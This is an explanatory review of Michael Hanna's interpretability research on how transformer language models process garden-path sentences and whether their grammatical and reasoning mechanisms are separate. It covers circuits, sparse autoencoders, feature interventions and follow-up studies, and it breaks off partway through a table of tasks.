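# Michael Hanna's studies of sentence processing and linguistic competence in language models

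## What Hanna and his co-authors asked, and the tools they used

Michael Hanna works on interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The networks he studies are language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, and most of his questions about them come from linguistics and cognitive science. In one study he and Aaron Mueller looked for the internal signals that decide how a model reads a temporarily ambiguous sentence. It appeared at the NAACL conference in spring 2025 as Hanna and Mueller (2025), *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. In the other he worked with Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle, and they asked whether grammar and word knowledge run on different machinery from reasoning and factual recall. The journal *Computational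 Linguistics* published it in March 2026 as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*

Hanna describes himself on his own page as a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam, supervised by Pezzelle and Belinkov. This may be out of date, since the page *Michael Hanna* from ELLIS, a European AI research network, gives August 2026 as the end of his doctorate. His behavioural research compares a model's inputs with its outputs, while his mechanistic research intervenes on the network's internals. He intervenes because interpretability, his field, often yields explanations that "look correct, but are misleading", as he writes in his *Fellowship Proposal*. If changing a part of the network changes the output in the way an explanation predicts, the explanation has passed at least one test.

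### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence is one whose opening suggests one structure but which turns out to have another. For example, a reader who sees "After the politician signed the bill" will usually take the bill to be what the politician signed. A comma after "bill" confirms that reading. If the next word is "was" instead, "signed" has no object, and "the bill" is the subject of the main clause. "The guitarist knew the song" is similarly ambiguous. If a period follows, the song is what the guitarist knew, but if "was too long" follows, the guitarist knew *that the song was too long*. The garden-path reading is the structure that the opening suggests and the rest of the sentence rules out, and the non-garden-path reading is the other one.

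Readers slow down at the word that rules out the garden-path reading. Psycholinguists have long used these delays to argue about parsing, the process by which people work out a sentence's structure as the words arrive. They disagree about how many structures a reader holds at once. On a serial account, the reader picks one parse and follows it until a word rules it out. On a parallel account, the reader keeps several parses going, and "was" changes how much weight each one gets. Psycholinguists also disagree about what the reader does when the preferred parse fails. The reader might repair it by detaching "the bill" from "signed" and attaching it elsewhere, or might discard it and reanalyse the sentence. The two disputes are connected because a reader who already holds the right parse has less need to repair or reanalyse.

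Language models show garden-path effects too. Researchers have compared how improbable each word is according to a model with how long people take to read it. The improbability rises where people slow down, but it underpredicts how much they slow down. These comparisons only examine the models' outputs. Other researchers have trained probes, small classifiers that predict grammatical structure from a model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

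Hanna and Mueller wanted evidence about what the model uses, so they asked the psycholinguists' questions about its internal workings. They also asked whether the model tracks syntax at all here or relies on shallow heuristics. They chose autoregressive models, which process text from left to right without access to later words. A language model always spreads its probability over many next words, so a little probability on "was" after "signed the bill" is no sign of a second parse. Better evidence of parallel parses would be separate internal signals for the two readings, each influencing the output.

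### Formal and functional competence

The journal article takes its question from neuroscience. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) divides linguistic competence into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right. It includes knowing which strings could be words ("blick" could be English, "bnick" could not), how parts of words combine, which word meanings fit which slots in a sentence, and how words form sentences ("The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", not "is asleep"). Functional competence is using language to do things in the world. It depends on abilities that are not specific to language, including formal reasoning, knowledge of facts and common sense, keeping track of a situation as a text unfolds, and social reasoning.

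The case for the division comes from studies of the brain. A set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences. Mahowald and colleagues cite scanning studies in which these areas do not respond to arithmetic, logic, computer code, music or reasoning about other people's minds. They also cite cases of people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language but can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) call these areas the core language network in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, and describe it as strongly interconnected and selective for language. Importantly for the comparison with models, the network responds to both syntax and word meaning, with no separate region for each.

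Mahowald and colleagues then suggest that models which use language as people do would need, or at least benefit from, a similar separation. Engineers could build it in, for example by attaching a separate memory or reasoning module to a language model, or it could emerge during training. Current models have no built-in separation of this kind, so Hanna and colleagues looked for an emergent one. Finding none would leave open the possibility that new architectures or training methods would help, while finding one in models that still reasoned badly would suggest that separation alone is not enough for good reasoning.

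The premise that models are weak at functional tasks fits recent models less well. Mahowald and colleagues' examples include GPT-3 failing at three-digit addition and GPT-4 at arithmetic with large numbers, and neither is a guide to current systems. In their 2026 article, Hanna and colleagues wrote that recent models had "markedly improved reasoning abilities", which they credited to intensive post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. They still saw functional tasks as harder for models to learn than grammar. But reasoning improved without anyone building a language module into the models, which weakens the engineering argument for such a module. This does not affect the scientific question of whether training produces the division by itself.

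Neuroscientists also dispute the brain side of the analogy. Murphy and Woolnough (2024), in *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, object to relying on functional MRI to test what is selective for language, and to a "monolithic conception" of the network. Functional MRI measures blood flow, which is a slow signal, and syntactic processing is fast. Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, go further and call a single, unified language network "a misconception". They stress the connections between the classical language areas and the rest of the brain, including memory, executive control, the thalamus and the cerebellum. Some of their case is compatible with the account of Mahowald and colleagues, who would class understanding "It is cold in here" as a request to close the window as functional competence. The clinical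 evidence is harder to reconcile with that account, because strokes in the thalamus, well outside the frontal and temporal areas, often leave people with trouble finding words and their meanings.

In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) argue that the usual method of identifying and testing the network is circular. Researchers usually find the network by comparing brain activity during connected language with activity during scrambled or meaningless material, then test the regions they have found for selectivity to language. A newer study partly answers this objection. Stanford University (2026) reported that Cory Shain and colleagues used 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people to look for regions whose activity rises and falls together. They found the network "from the activity in the brain alone", in Shain's words, and did so within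 individual brains, which also weakens the complaint that it appears only in averages. They still used functional MRI, so Murphy and Woolnough's objection to the technique still applies.

Another objection concerns development. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that even if adults use different mechanisms for language and thought, it does not follow that the two developed separately. That seems right, and it bears on the hope that training can produce the same division.

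The dispute affects how to interpret a negative result in Hanna's work, though not whether the measurements on a model are valid. If the brain has no unified language network either, a model without one resembles the brain in that respect.

### Circuits and ablation

Both studies concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. These components share a running total, the residual stream, which starts as the representation of the input token. Each component reads the stream and adds its result to the total.

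The input to each component is the sum of the outputs of the components before it. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one, and change what one component contributes to another without changing the rest of the sum. A circuit is a small part of this graph that is meant to be enough to produce the model's behaviour on one task. Hanna and colleagues say it is generally no more than 5% of the graph.

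The basic experiment is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and seeing how the output changes. The crude way is to set the contribution to zero. But ordinary activations are seldom zero, so this can push the network into states it never otherwise enters, and performance may then drop for reasons unrelated to what the component does. Hanna and colleagues make this criticism of earlier searches for a language network in models. In 2024 AlKhamissi and colleagues picked out the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, set them to zero, and saw performance fall. But certain outlier neurons have values up to twenty times those of their neighbours. A search for large differences will tend to pick them up, and even recording their values imprecisely severely damages a model's performance, so the fall may have had little to do with language.

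The gentler method replaces a contribution with its value on another input. Hanna and colleagues pair each clean input with a corrupted one of the same length that should produce a very different answer. In one task, which uses invented nouns, the clean input is "First, there was one trult. Now, there are two", which should be followed by "trults", and the corrupted input is "First, there were two trults. Now, there is one", which should be followed by "trult". The metric is the model's raw score for "trults" minus its score for "trult". Because the two inputs are so similar, a circuit found this way explains the choice between singular and plural, but it may leave out whatever makes the model produce a noun there at all.

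Damage from ablation shows only that a part is needed. To find out whether a circuit is enough, Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean input while every edge *outside* the circuit carries its value from the corrupted input. The result is the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full model's task performance that it recovers alone:

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the full model's metric on the clean input, m_0 is its metric when it runs entirely on the corrupted input, and m_C is the circuit's metric. In the article's toy example, the full model scores 3.51, the corrupted run −2.41 and the circuit 3.29. The circuit recovers 5.70 of a possible 5.92 points, so F is about 0.96.

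A value of 1 means the circuit fully matches the model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. A value between them means the circuit lacks edges that help with the task. A value above 1 is also a flaw, because the circuit has left out edges that work against the right answer, and those are part of the model's mechanism too. In practice, researchers accept values somewhat below 1, because getting closer would require adding many edges that each have very little effect.

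Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) distinguish necessary components from sufficient ones in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, a study of subject-verb agreement. They call a component necessary if replacing its activation with an average eliminates the model's preference for the right verb form. They call it sufficient if swapping in its activation from the same sentence with the noun's number changed ("keys" for "key") moves the verb prediction about as far as swapping the noun itself would. They avoid faithfulness because it requires deciding what counts as everything else, which is hard for a single component.

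### Finding the parts that matter

To find a circuit, one needs to know how much each part contributes. The indirect effect of a component or edge is how much the metric changes when one ablates it. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every edge, which is too slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates it from slopes instead:

indirect effect ≈ (change in activation) × (slope of the metric with respect to that activation)

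Two forward passes, one on the clean input and one on the corrupted input, give all the changes in activation, and one backward pass gives all the slopes. The number of passes therefore no longer depends on the number of edges. Hanna and colleagues then keep the edges whose estimates are largest in absolute value, so that the circuit includes parts that hurt performance as well as parts that help.

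The slope at a single point can give a wrong estimate of an activation's effect. Suppose the metric rises by the same amount as an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is now 3, the slope there is 0, so the estimated effect is 0, although setting the activation to zero would lower the metric by 1. Averaging the slope over intermediate points fixes this. At 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 the slopes are 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the activation of 3 gives the correct effect of 1. Integrated gradients is based on this idea, and both of Hanna's studies use a version of the method.

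Yao and colleagues use a newer variant, relevance patching, which computes less noisy slopes by holding the network's nonlinear steps fixed. The results are still estimates, so the researchers treat the ranking as a source of hypotheses and check the candidates by intervening on them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A circuit of attention heads and MLPs shows where a computation happens but not what the parts stand for. Single neurons are not much better, because many respond to unrelated things. Hanna and Mueller mention one that is active for sentences about song meanings, objects in containers and historical dates. For the garden-path study they therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Two equations define one:

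f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

In the first equation, x is the list of activations from some part of the model. The autoencoder subtracts an offset b_d, multiplies by a matrix of learned weights W_e, adds another offset b_e, and applies ReLU, which sets every negative result to zero. The result, f, is the sparse code, and each of its dimensions is a feature. In the second, another matrix, W_d, turns the code back into x̂, an approximation of the original activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity in f, so that most features are zero on any given input. Each autoencoder for the smaller of the two models Hanna and Mueller studied has 32,768 features.

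Features, like attention heads, can be the nodes of a circuit. A feature's indirect effect is the change in the metric from setting the feature to zero. The estimate of this effect is the feature's activation times the slope, again averaged over intermediate points. Hanna and Mueller argue that zero is the right replacement value because a feature is nonzero only when it pushes the activations away from their average, so setting it to zero removes only that push.

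Using features requires someone to train autoencoders for each model, so Hanna and colleagues, who had five models to compare, worked with components and neurons instead. Faithfulness is also a poorer test for feature circuits. A circuit small enough for a person to read may fail to reproduce the model's behaviour once everything else is removed, even if every feature in it matters. Hanna acknowledges this in his proposal. Researchers often resort to changing features and checking that the output changes as the features' apparent meaning predicts, a procedure he calls "non-standardized, ad-hoc".

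## How language models read garden-path sentences

Hanna and Mueller studied Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2b, which has about 2 billion. Both are much smaller than current systems, but other researchers had already published sparse autoencoders for them. Most of the detailed results are for Pythia, and Gemma serves mainly as a check.

### The sentences and the measure

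The dataset has 72 sentences, adapted from a set that Suhas Arehalli and colleagues published in 2022, with 24 for each of three structures. Each structure's name gives the garden-path reading first and the actual reading second.

- NP/Z: in "After the politician signed the bill", the verb takes either a noun phrase (NP) as its object or nothing (Z, for zero).
- NP/S: in "The guitarist knew the song", the verb takes either a noun phrase or a whole embedded sentence (S).
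- MV/RR: in "The woman brought the mail", "brought" is either the main verb (MV) or part of a reduced relative clause (RR), meaning "the woman who was brought the mail".

Hanna and Mueller also wrote two unambiguous versions of each sentence by changing the verb. "After the politician rejected the bill" allows only the garden-path reading because "rejected" needs an object, while "arrived" cannot take one and so allows only the other reading. The set is small and handmade because they kept every sentence to the same number of tokens, so that they could average a feature's importance at a given position over many sentences.

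They measured the model's interpretation of a sentence by the probabilities of possible next tokens. A comma (for NP/Z) or a full stop (for the other two structures) counted towards the garden-path reading, and "was" counted towards the non-garden-path reading.

Changing the verb moved these probabilities in the right direction in both models. By this measure, both models favoured the garden-path reading of the ambiguous NP/Z and MV/RR sentences, but the non-garden-path reading of the NP/S ones. People also have less trouble with NP/S sentences than with NP/Z sentences.

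The measure is crude. In Pythia, "arrived" should have reversed the preference for the comma but only reduced it to about zero. Hanna and Mueller attribute this partly to the test sentences, which lack the comma a writer would normally put after "arrived". With that comma, the models do prefer "was". "Was" is also only one of many words that could continue the sentence, but early runs with sets of words gave the same results, so they kept the single tokens. The problem was worse for MV/RR. Where only the non-garden-path reading was possible, Pythia gave both test tokens little probability and favoured "to", which does not clearly distinguish the readings, so they dropped MV/RR from the main analyses.

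### What the circuits contain

Hanna and Mueller found the circuits by estimating each feature's indirect effect on the difference between the two probabilities and keeping the features with the largest effects. They labelled these features by hand, looking at the text on which each was most active, because they had found that language models were poor annotators of syntactic features.

In Pythia's NP/Z circuit, the embeddings and the first two layers consist mostly of word detectors. For example, feature 8,234 in layer 0 is active only on the word "the". Somewhat higher layers have features for past-tense transitive verbs, and for "the" before a subject or before an object. The later layers have features for subject nouns, object nouns and the ends of subordinate clauses.

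Feature 4/14907, one of the clause-end detectors, is active wherever a clause could end, since a model that reads from left to right has no access to later words. This separates the two NP/Z readings well, because the clause can end at "bill" on the garden-path reading and ends at "signed" on the other. Feature 4/8505 is active mainly on object nouns and on nouns in prepositional phrases. English pronouns take the same form in both positions ("him", not "he"), so Hanna and Mueller see this feature as a hint that the model has learned a general grammatical category. In the NP/S circuit, feature 3/835 favours the non-garden-path reading. It is active on the subjects of embedded clauses, such as "the United States" in "to learn how the United States".

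Syntactic features affect the model's reading in the expected direction. The feature that detects "the" also affects it, although "the" is equally compatible with both readings. Hanna and Mueller excluded other features that seem to activate at random or that activate on almost all text. They conclude that a model may do well on a syntactic test for reasons its testers did not anticipate.

The warning is sensible, but word detectors are weak evidence for it. Any parser has to identify the words it is parsing, and removing the detector for "the" also removes information that the later syntactic features may need. Evidence that word detectors affected the output without passing through those features would be stronger. Hanna and Mueller did not test what the connections between features do, so the question is unresolved.

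The circuits are also far from complete, as their faithfulness values show.

| Model | Structure | Features in circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |

A value of 1 would be a full match. At 0.20, Pythia's NP/S circuit recovers a fifth of the full model's preference between the two continuations, about what earlier work with this method achieved for subject-verb agreement. At 3.48, the NP/Z circuit's preference is more than three times the full model's, probably because the circuit lacks many features that reduce this preference. Each value is an average of ratios, so a few sentences on which the full model shows almost no effect could inflate it. The test also helps the circuits by including every feature in the lowest layers, whether or not it passed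 the threshold.

Adding features brings faithfulness closer to 1, but slowly and unevenly. Getting close takes many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. Hanna and Mueller therefore claim to have described only the most influential features, not the whole mechanism. This is enough to show that syntactic features matter but not how much they contribute, since the unlabelled features could be mostly syntactic or mostly something else.

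### Changing the reading

Hanna and Mueller tested their labels by changing the features while the model ran. For NP/Z sentences, where Pythia leans towards the garden-path reading, they tried to induce the other one:

1. At the verb ("signed"), they set the clause-end detectors to 2.0, as if the clause stopped there.
2. At the final noun ("bill"), they set the clause-end detectors to 0.
3. At the same noun, they set the subject detectors to 2.0 and the object detectors to 0.
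4. They let the model finish and compared the probabilities of the comma and "was".

For NP/S sentences, they pushed the model towards the garden-path reading instead. They set the object detectors to 2.0 and the subject detectors to 0 at the final noun, and turned off the features for verbs that introduce an embedded clause. As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen features.

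The preference reversed for both structures, while changing random features had almost no effect. The preferences reversed again when Hanna and Mueller repeated the experiment with the same features on a larger benchmark, which includes the original set and has 7,952 NP/Z and 7,948 NP/S sentences. This second test is a valuable check because they had found the features using only 24 sentences per structure.

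Still, they had selected these features for their effect on the same probabilities they were now measuring, so some change was to be expected. It is more informative that the change went in the direction the labels predict, but even this is not a fully independent test, because they had labelled the features partly by looking at which tokens' probabilities changed most when they ablated each one. The activation they set was also high. On the ambiguous sentences, Pythia's reading-specific features have average activations between 0.27 and 0.41, so 2.0 is roughly five to seven times the usual level. The experiment shows that these features can determine the reading when strongly activated, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute in ordinary use.

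In Gemma, whose features have much larger activations, Hanna and Mueller used a value of 100 instead of 2.0. The NP/Z preference reversed as before. For NP/S, the probability of a full stop rose from 5 in a million to 4 in a thousand, while that of "was" fell to 1 in a billion. This made the full stop more likely than "was", but other continuations held over 99% of the probability, and Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that some had probably overtaken both. The intervention clearly suppressed the original reading, but it is much less clear whether it produced the garden-path reading.

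### One reading or two

Hanna and Mueller define a model as considering a single reading if an ambiguous sentence activates only the features for that reading. They ran Pythia on the ambiguous sentences and recorded the labelled features in layers 3 to 5. For both structures, more than half of the features for each reading were active, with the averages of 0.27 to 0.41 mentioned above. At least some sentences must have activated both groups of features, because the two shares could not both exceed a half if each sentence activated only one group. The averages alone would not show this.

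Parse probes provide the second line of evidence. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) trained probes to predict the steps of a parser that keeps unfinished pieces of the sentence on a stack. At each step, the parser either links the top two pieces, in one direction or the other, or leaves them unlinked and moves on to the next word. The most successful probe takes the model's activations for the main words of those two pieces and gives a probability for each action.

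Eisape and colleagues tested their probes on GPT-2 with NP/Z sentence openings such as "Even though the band left the party". When they edited the model's activations so that the probe gave one parse a higher probability, continuations that fit that parse became more likely. This worked only with the most successful probe, and they call the effects "small in absolute terms".

Hanna and Mueller trained probes of the same kind on Pythia and applied them to the verb and the final noun of each ambiguous sentence. Only the garden-path reading links "signed" to "bill". The probes favoured a link for NP/Z sentences and no link for NP/S sentences, which matches the behavioural result. They gave moderate probability to both readings in every layer except the last, where the probes work poorly.

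This evidence is weaker than it looks. When Hanna and Mueller ran the probes on the unambiguous sentences, the probes mostly gave the correct reading a higher probability, but they usually gave the impossible one some probability too. Finding that they give some probability to both readings of an ambiguous sentence therefore doesn't show much. The probes also rely on many of the same features as the circuit, so they aren't an independent source of evidence. In layers 3 and 4, 35% to 45% of the circuit's features were also among the most important for the probe, compared with almost none expected by chance.

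Active features for both readings could amount to two parses, but they could equally be one state of uncertainty about whether "bill" is a subject or an object. A parse involves more than labelling a noun. If "bill" is the subject of the main clause, the subordinate clause must have ended at "signed". Evidence for two parses would be that the features for each reading work as a group, so that strengthening the clause-end detectors at "signed" also strengthens the subject detectors at "bill". Hanna and Mueller changed these features together, so their experiment cannot show this. It is safer to conclude that the model keeps information favouring each reading and that both kinds affect its output.

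Hanna and Mueller distinguish between representing an ambiguity and recognising it. A model can have features for both readings without any mechanism that registers them as mutually exclusive. Recognition matters for jokes and polite evasions, where the ambiguity is intended, but Hanna and Mueller leave it to future work.

If models keep several readings, that might explain why they underpredict how much people slow down. A reader committed to one parse should be more surprised by "was" than a model that still gives the other parse some weight. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, cite Hanna and Mueller's work in support of this idea and then test it. They used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict words together with an explicit parse, and varied the maximum number of parses the model could keep from 1 to 1,000. Keeping fewer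 parses increased the predicted delays, but these remained orders of magnitude too small, even when the researchers removed every parse consistent with the correct reading. These grammars are not transformers, but the result makes it unlikely that the number of parses accounts for much of the gap between predicted and human delays.

*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on garden-path sentences to fit human reading times. Their word probabilities then matched readers' slowdowns on garden-path sentences the models had not seen. The gap between models and human readers is therefore not inevitable, though this result doesn't show that ordinary training would close it.

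### How far to trust the features

All the feature results depend on sparse autoencoders, and confidence in these has fallen since Hanna and Mueller published. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared normally trained autoencoders with versions in which some weights stayed at or near random values. On activations from Gemma-2-2b, the best of these versions did about as well as the normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted editing of the model's outputs. On artificial data with known features, some much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

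The current benchmarks are not very reliable, and better ones would help. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from the standard test suite and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. At some settings, autoencoders scored lower on both measures the longer they trained.

The intervention results still stand despite these findings, because setting a feature to 2.0 adds a particular pattern to the model's activations, and that pattern changed the reading regardless of the autoencoder's overall quality. The findings cast more doubt on the feature labels, since with so many features to choose from, some will resemble "subject detectors" by chance. Hanna and Mueller's control, which used random features from the same autoencoder, does not address this problem. A stricter control would be to train an autoencoder with partly random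 weights, select and label its features in the same way, and test whether they also reverse the reading.

Standard sparse autoencoders may also miss information about a sentence's parse, because they encode each token separately and a parse depends on relations between tokens. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes a test on Gemma-2-2b with sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. When the researchers grouped words by the similarity of their autoencoder codes, the groups followed the misleading parse. They recovered the correct parse with a method that first separates out what the earlier context predicts. This does not contradict Hanna and Mueller, who looked at individual features, not overall similarity, but it suggests that standard autoencoders may understate how much the model represents about the correct reading. The researchers did not intervene on the codes for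 these sentences, so their result shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it.

Three studies that don't use autoencoders support the view that models use abstract syntax, though none of them concerns temporary ambiguity. In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues traced most of subject-verb agreement to 18 neurons and one attention head, and the same circuit worked on other sentence types and on text from Wikipedia. The other two studies examined questions and similar constructions, in which a word like "what" is understood as the object of a later verb, and used trained interventions to find where a model encodes this relation. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) reports that models use shared mechanisms for several such constructions. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) finds that the mechanism carries over better to sentences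 where the model represents the relation more strongly.

In the closest follow-up, *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) gave 24 models of up to 70 billion parameters a garden-path sentence such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by the start of another, such as "While the nurse washed the baby". Ding tested whether the first sentence made the models more inclined to treat "the baby" as the object of "washed". To rule out effects of punctuation and of the verb itself, Ding compared the first sentence with versions that had a comma or a verb like "slept", which takes no object. In the main set of 22 models, the abandoned reading, in which the man hunted the deer, roughly doubled the odds of an object on average. That is about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object.

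Ding then replaced the internal activations at "the deer", which the model computes before it reaches "ran". This removed almost all of the effect in the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Much larger models therefore also represent the object reading at the noun, where Hanna and Mueller found it in Pythia, and use it when processing later text.

Ding's results also help show whether models rely on shallow heuristics. In "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", the words "hunted the deer" still appear together, but the grammar rules out the deer as an object. This sentence produced only 12% of the garden-path effect in the median model, which suggests that the model uses syntax. It produced 45% in Llama-3.1-70B, so that large model responds to the sequence of words as well as to the structure.

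## Which parts of a model different language tasks share

If a model uses the same machinery for two tasks, the circuits for those tasks should have parts in common. Hanna and his co-authors looked for common parts in both studies. In the first, they asked whether the features that determine a model's reading of a garden-path sentence also help it answer questions about that sentence. In the second, they compared circuits for formal and functional tasks. Their main measure is intersection over union (IoU):

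IoU = (parts in both circuits) / (parts in either circuit)

IoU is 0 for circuits with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones, so circuits of different sizes cannot reach 1. For example, the circuit for subject-verb agreement has on average 0.71% of a model's edges, and the circuit for completing "Roses are a type of" has 4.75%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their IoU would be only 0.71/4.75, or about 0.15. Two circuits that each had a random 2% of the model's edges would share 0.04% of the edges and together cover 3.96%, for an IoU of about 0.01. An IoU of 0.1 can therefore be far above chance even though it looks low.

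A second measure, recall, is the share of one circuit's parts that another circuit also contains. In the nested circuits example, the larger circuit's recall of the smaller one would be 1.

### Answering questions about a garden-path sentence

People often keep a wrong reading after the rest of the sentence has ruled it out. Kiel Christianson and colleagues showed this in 2001 with questions about sentences such as "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly". Readers tend to understand that the dog barked but still believe that the boy washed it.

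Hanna and Mueller turned the dispute over repair and reanalysis into a question about which features a model relies on from the disambiguating word onwards. On their definition, a model repairs its reading if it relies on reading-specific features it computed earlier, such as subject and object detectors, though it may use some and ignore others. It reanalyses if the only earlier features it relies on are ones that favour neither reading, such as word detectors, and it might then compute new reading-specific features. Repair cannot mean rewriting the old features because, as Ding points out, a model of this type computes its representation of each token when it reads that token and can only retrieve it afterwards.

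The test used two questions per sentence, one with the answer Yes and one with the answer No. For "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means the boy who was fed the chicken smiled, the questions were "Did the boy smile?" and "Did the boy feed the chicken?" Pythia scored 50%, the same as a model that always gives the same answer, so the analysis relies on Gemma, which scored 83.3% on NP/S sentences and 70.9% on NP/Z sentences.

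Hanna and Mueller then looked for the features that most affected Gemma's choice between Yes and No. These barely overlapped with the features behind its next-word predictions, with an IoU of 0% for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z. Many of the top features simply promoted one answer, including some that are active on phrases like "Certainly" and "Of course". Strengthening or removing the subject and object detectors hardly changed Gemma's accuracy. Hanna and Mueller concluded that Gemma neither repairs its reading nor reanalyses the sentence as a person would, since the features behind its answers are not syntactic.

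The second half of this conclusion depends partly on the definition above, which counts a model as reanalysing if it ignores its old reading-specific features, whether or not it computes new ones. Hanna and Mueller accept that Gemma's behaviour is closer to reanalysis than to repair, and say only that it seems fundamentally different from the human process. They also do not rule out that their method missed a reanalysis circuit.

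The comparison could easily have missed features that the tasks share. Gemma's next-word circuits recover only 7% and 23% of its preference between the two continuations, so they probably leave out most of the features behind its reading, and Gemma could reuse those without adding to the overlap. It makes sense that the strongest features promote Yes or No, since the model needs something to produce the answer to any yes-or-no question. Averaging may also have hidden shared features. A feature for the correct reading should push towards Yes on "Did the boy smile?" and towards No on "Did the boy feed the chicken?" If Hanna and Mueller averaged its effects over both kinds of question, those effects would largely cancel, leaving the features that promote one answer regardless of the sentence.

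The interventions avoid these last two problems because they measure accuracy directly, but they use only 24 sentences per structure. Each accuracy is therefore based on 48 questions, and an accuracy of 70.9% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 82%. In one version, Hanna and Mueller removed the ten features that most favoured each reading. Removing the NP/S features did not change NP/S accuracy, and removing the NP/Z features changed NP/Z accuracy by at most one question.

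Oddly, the features for MV/RR sentences had more effect on the NP/Z questions. Removing those that favour the garden-path reading raised accuracy to 79.2%, and removing those that favour the other reading lowered it to 60.4%. (The paper's text describes the second change as an increase, but its table shows a fall.) Both changes are in the direction one would expect if Gemma used its reading to answer. The changes amount to only four and five questions, so they are weak evidence of reuse, but they make "changed little" a less secure summary.

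The accuracies also combine Yes and No questions, but only the No questions test whether the wrong reading lingers. If Gemma got every Yes question right, it got 10 of the 24 NP/Z No questions right.

### What people and larger models answer

Two newer studies asked people and many models the same kind of question. One of them, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), used sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". People answered 95.4% of simple questions correctly ("Did the deer run into the woods?") but only 37.0% of questions about the misreading ("Did the man hunt the deer?"). The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%.

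However, people also tended to answer yes after "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has no garden path. When the noun was a plausible object of the verb, the difference between the two word orders was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), and plausibility mattered more than word order overall. A yes may therefore be a sensible guess about what the man was hunting rather than the remains of an earlier parse. As Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge, the accurate answer is "not necessarily". Word order made a much clearer difference with verbs like "washed", where "the boy washed" means that he washed himself. A yes to Hanna and Mueller's questions may also be a sensible guess, since someone who knew that the song was too long very probably knew the song.

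The second study, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), tested 31 models with questions aimed at the misreading. People scored 13.3% on NP/Z sentences and 29.7% on NP/S sentences. These scores are not a fair baseline, because people saw each word for less than half a second and could not look back, while the models had access to the whole sentence. GPT-5 scored 32% and 45% when set to reason only a little before answering, and 55 and 47 points higher when set to reason at length. Several smaller models did worse on garden-path sentences when they reasoned first.

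GPT-5's improvement suggests that a capable model can recover the right structure if it can work through the sentence again. Hanna and Mueller's method could not have detected this, because they studied Gemma's immediate, one-token answer. Ding's results are another reason not to generalise from Gemma, because the largest models in that study did reuse an abandoned reading, though to complete a new sentence rather than answer a question.

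### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna and colleagues compared formal and functional competence using five tasks of each kind, plus the reverse of the capital-city task. They left out phonology because they could not test it in a text-based model, and social reasoning because the models did poorly at it.

| Group | Task | Example and expected continuation | Average share of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
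| Formal | Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet → are | 0.71% |
| Formal | Gendered pronouns | The heroine went home because → she | 0.40% |
| Formal | Negative polarity | The customer that the managers liked has → never (not "ever") | 2.24% |
| Formal | Hypernymy | Roses are a type of → flower | 4.75% |
| Formal | Wug test | First, there was one trult. Now there are two → trults | 2.08% |
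| Functional | Indirect object | Mary and John are at the store, and John gives some milk to → Mary | 3.24% |
| Functional | Entity tracking | The apple is in Box F and the computer in Box Q. Box F contains the → apple | 4.54% |
| Functional | Colored objects | I see an orange textbook and a red puzzle. What color is the textbook? → orange | 3.00% |
| Functional | Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 → 43 or later | 1.05% |
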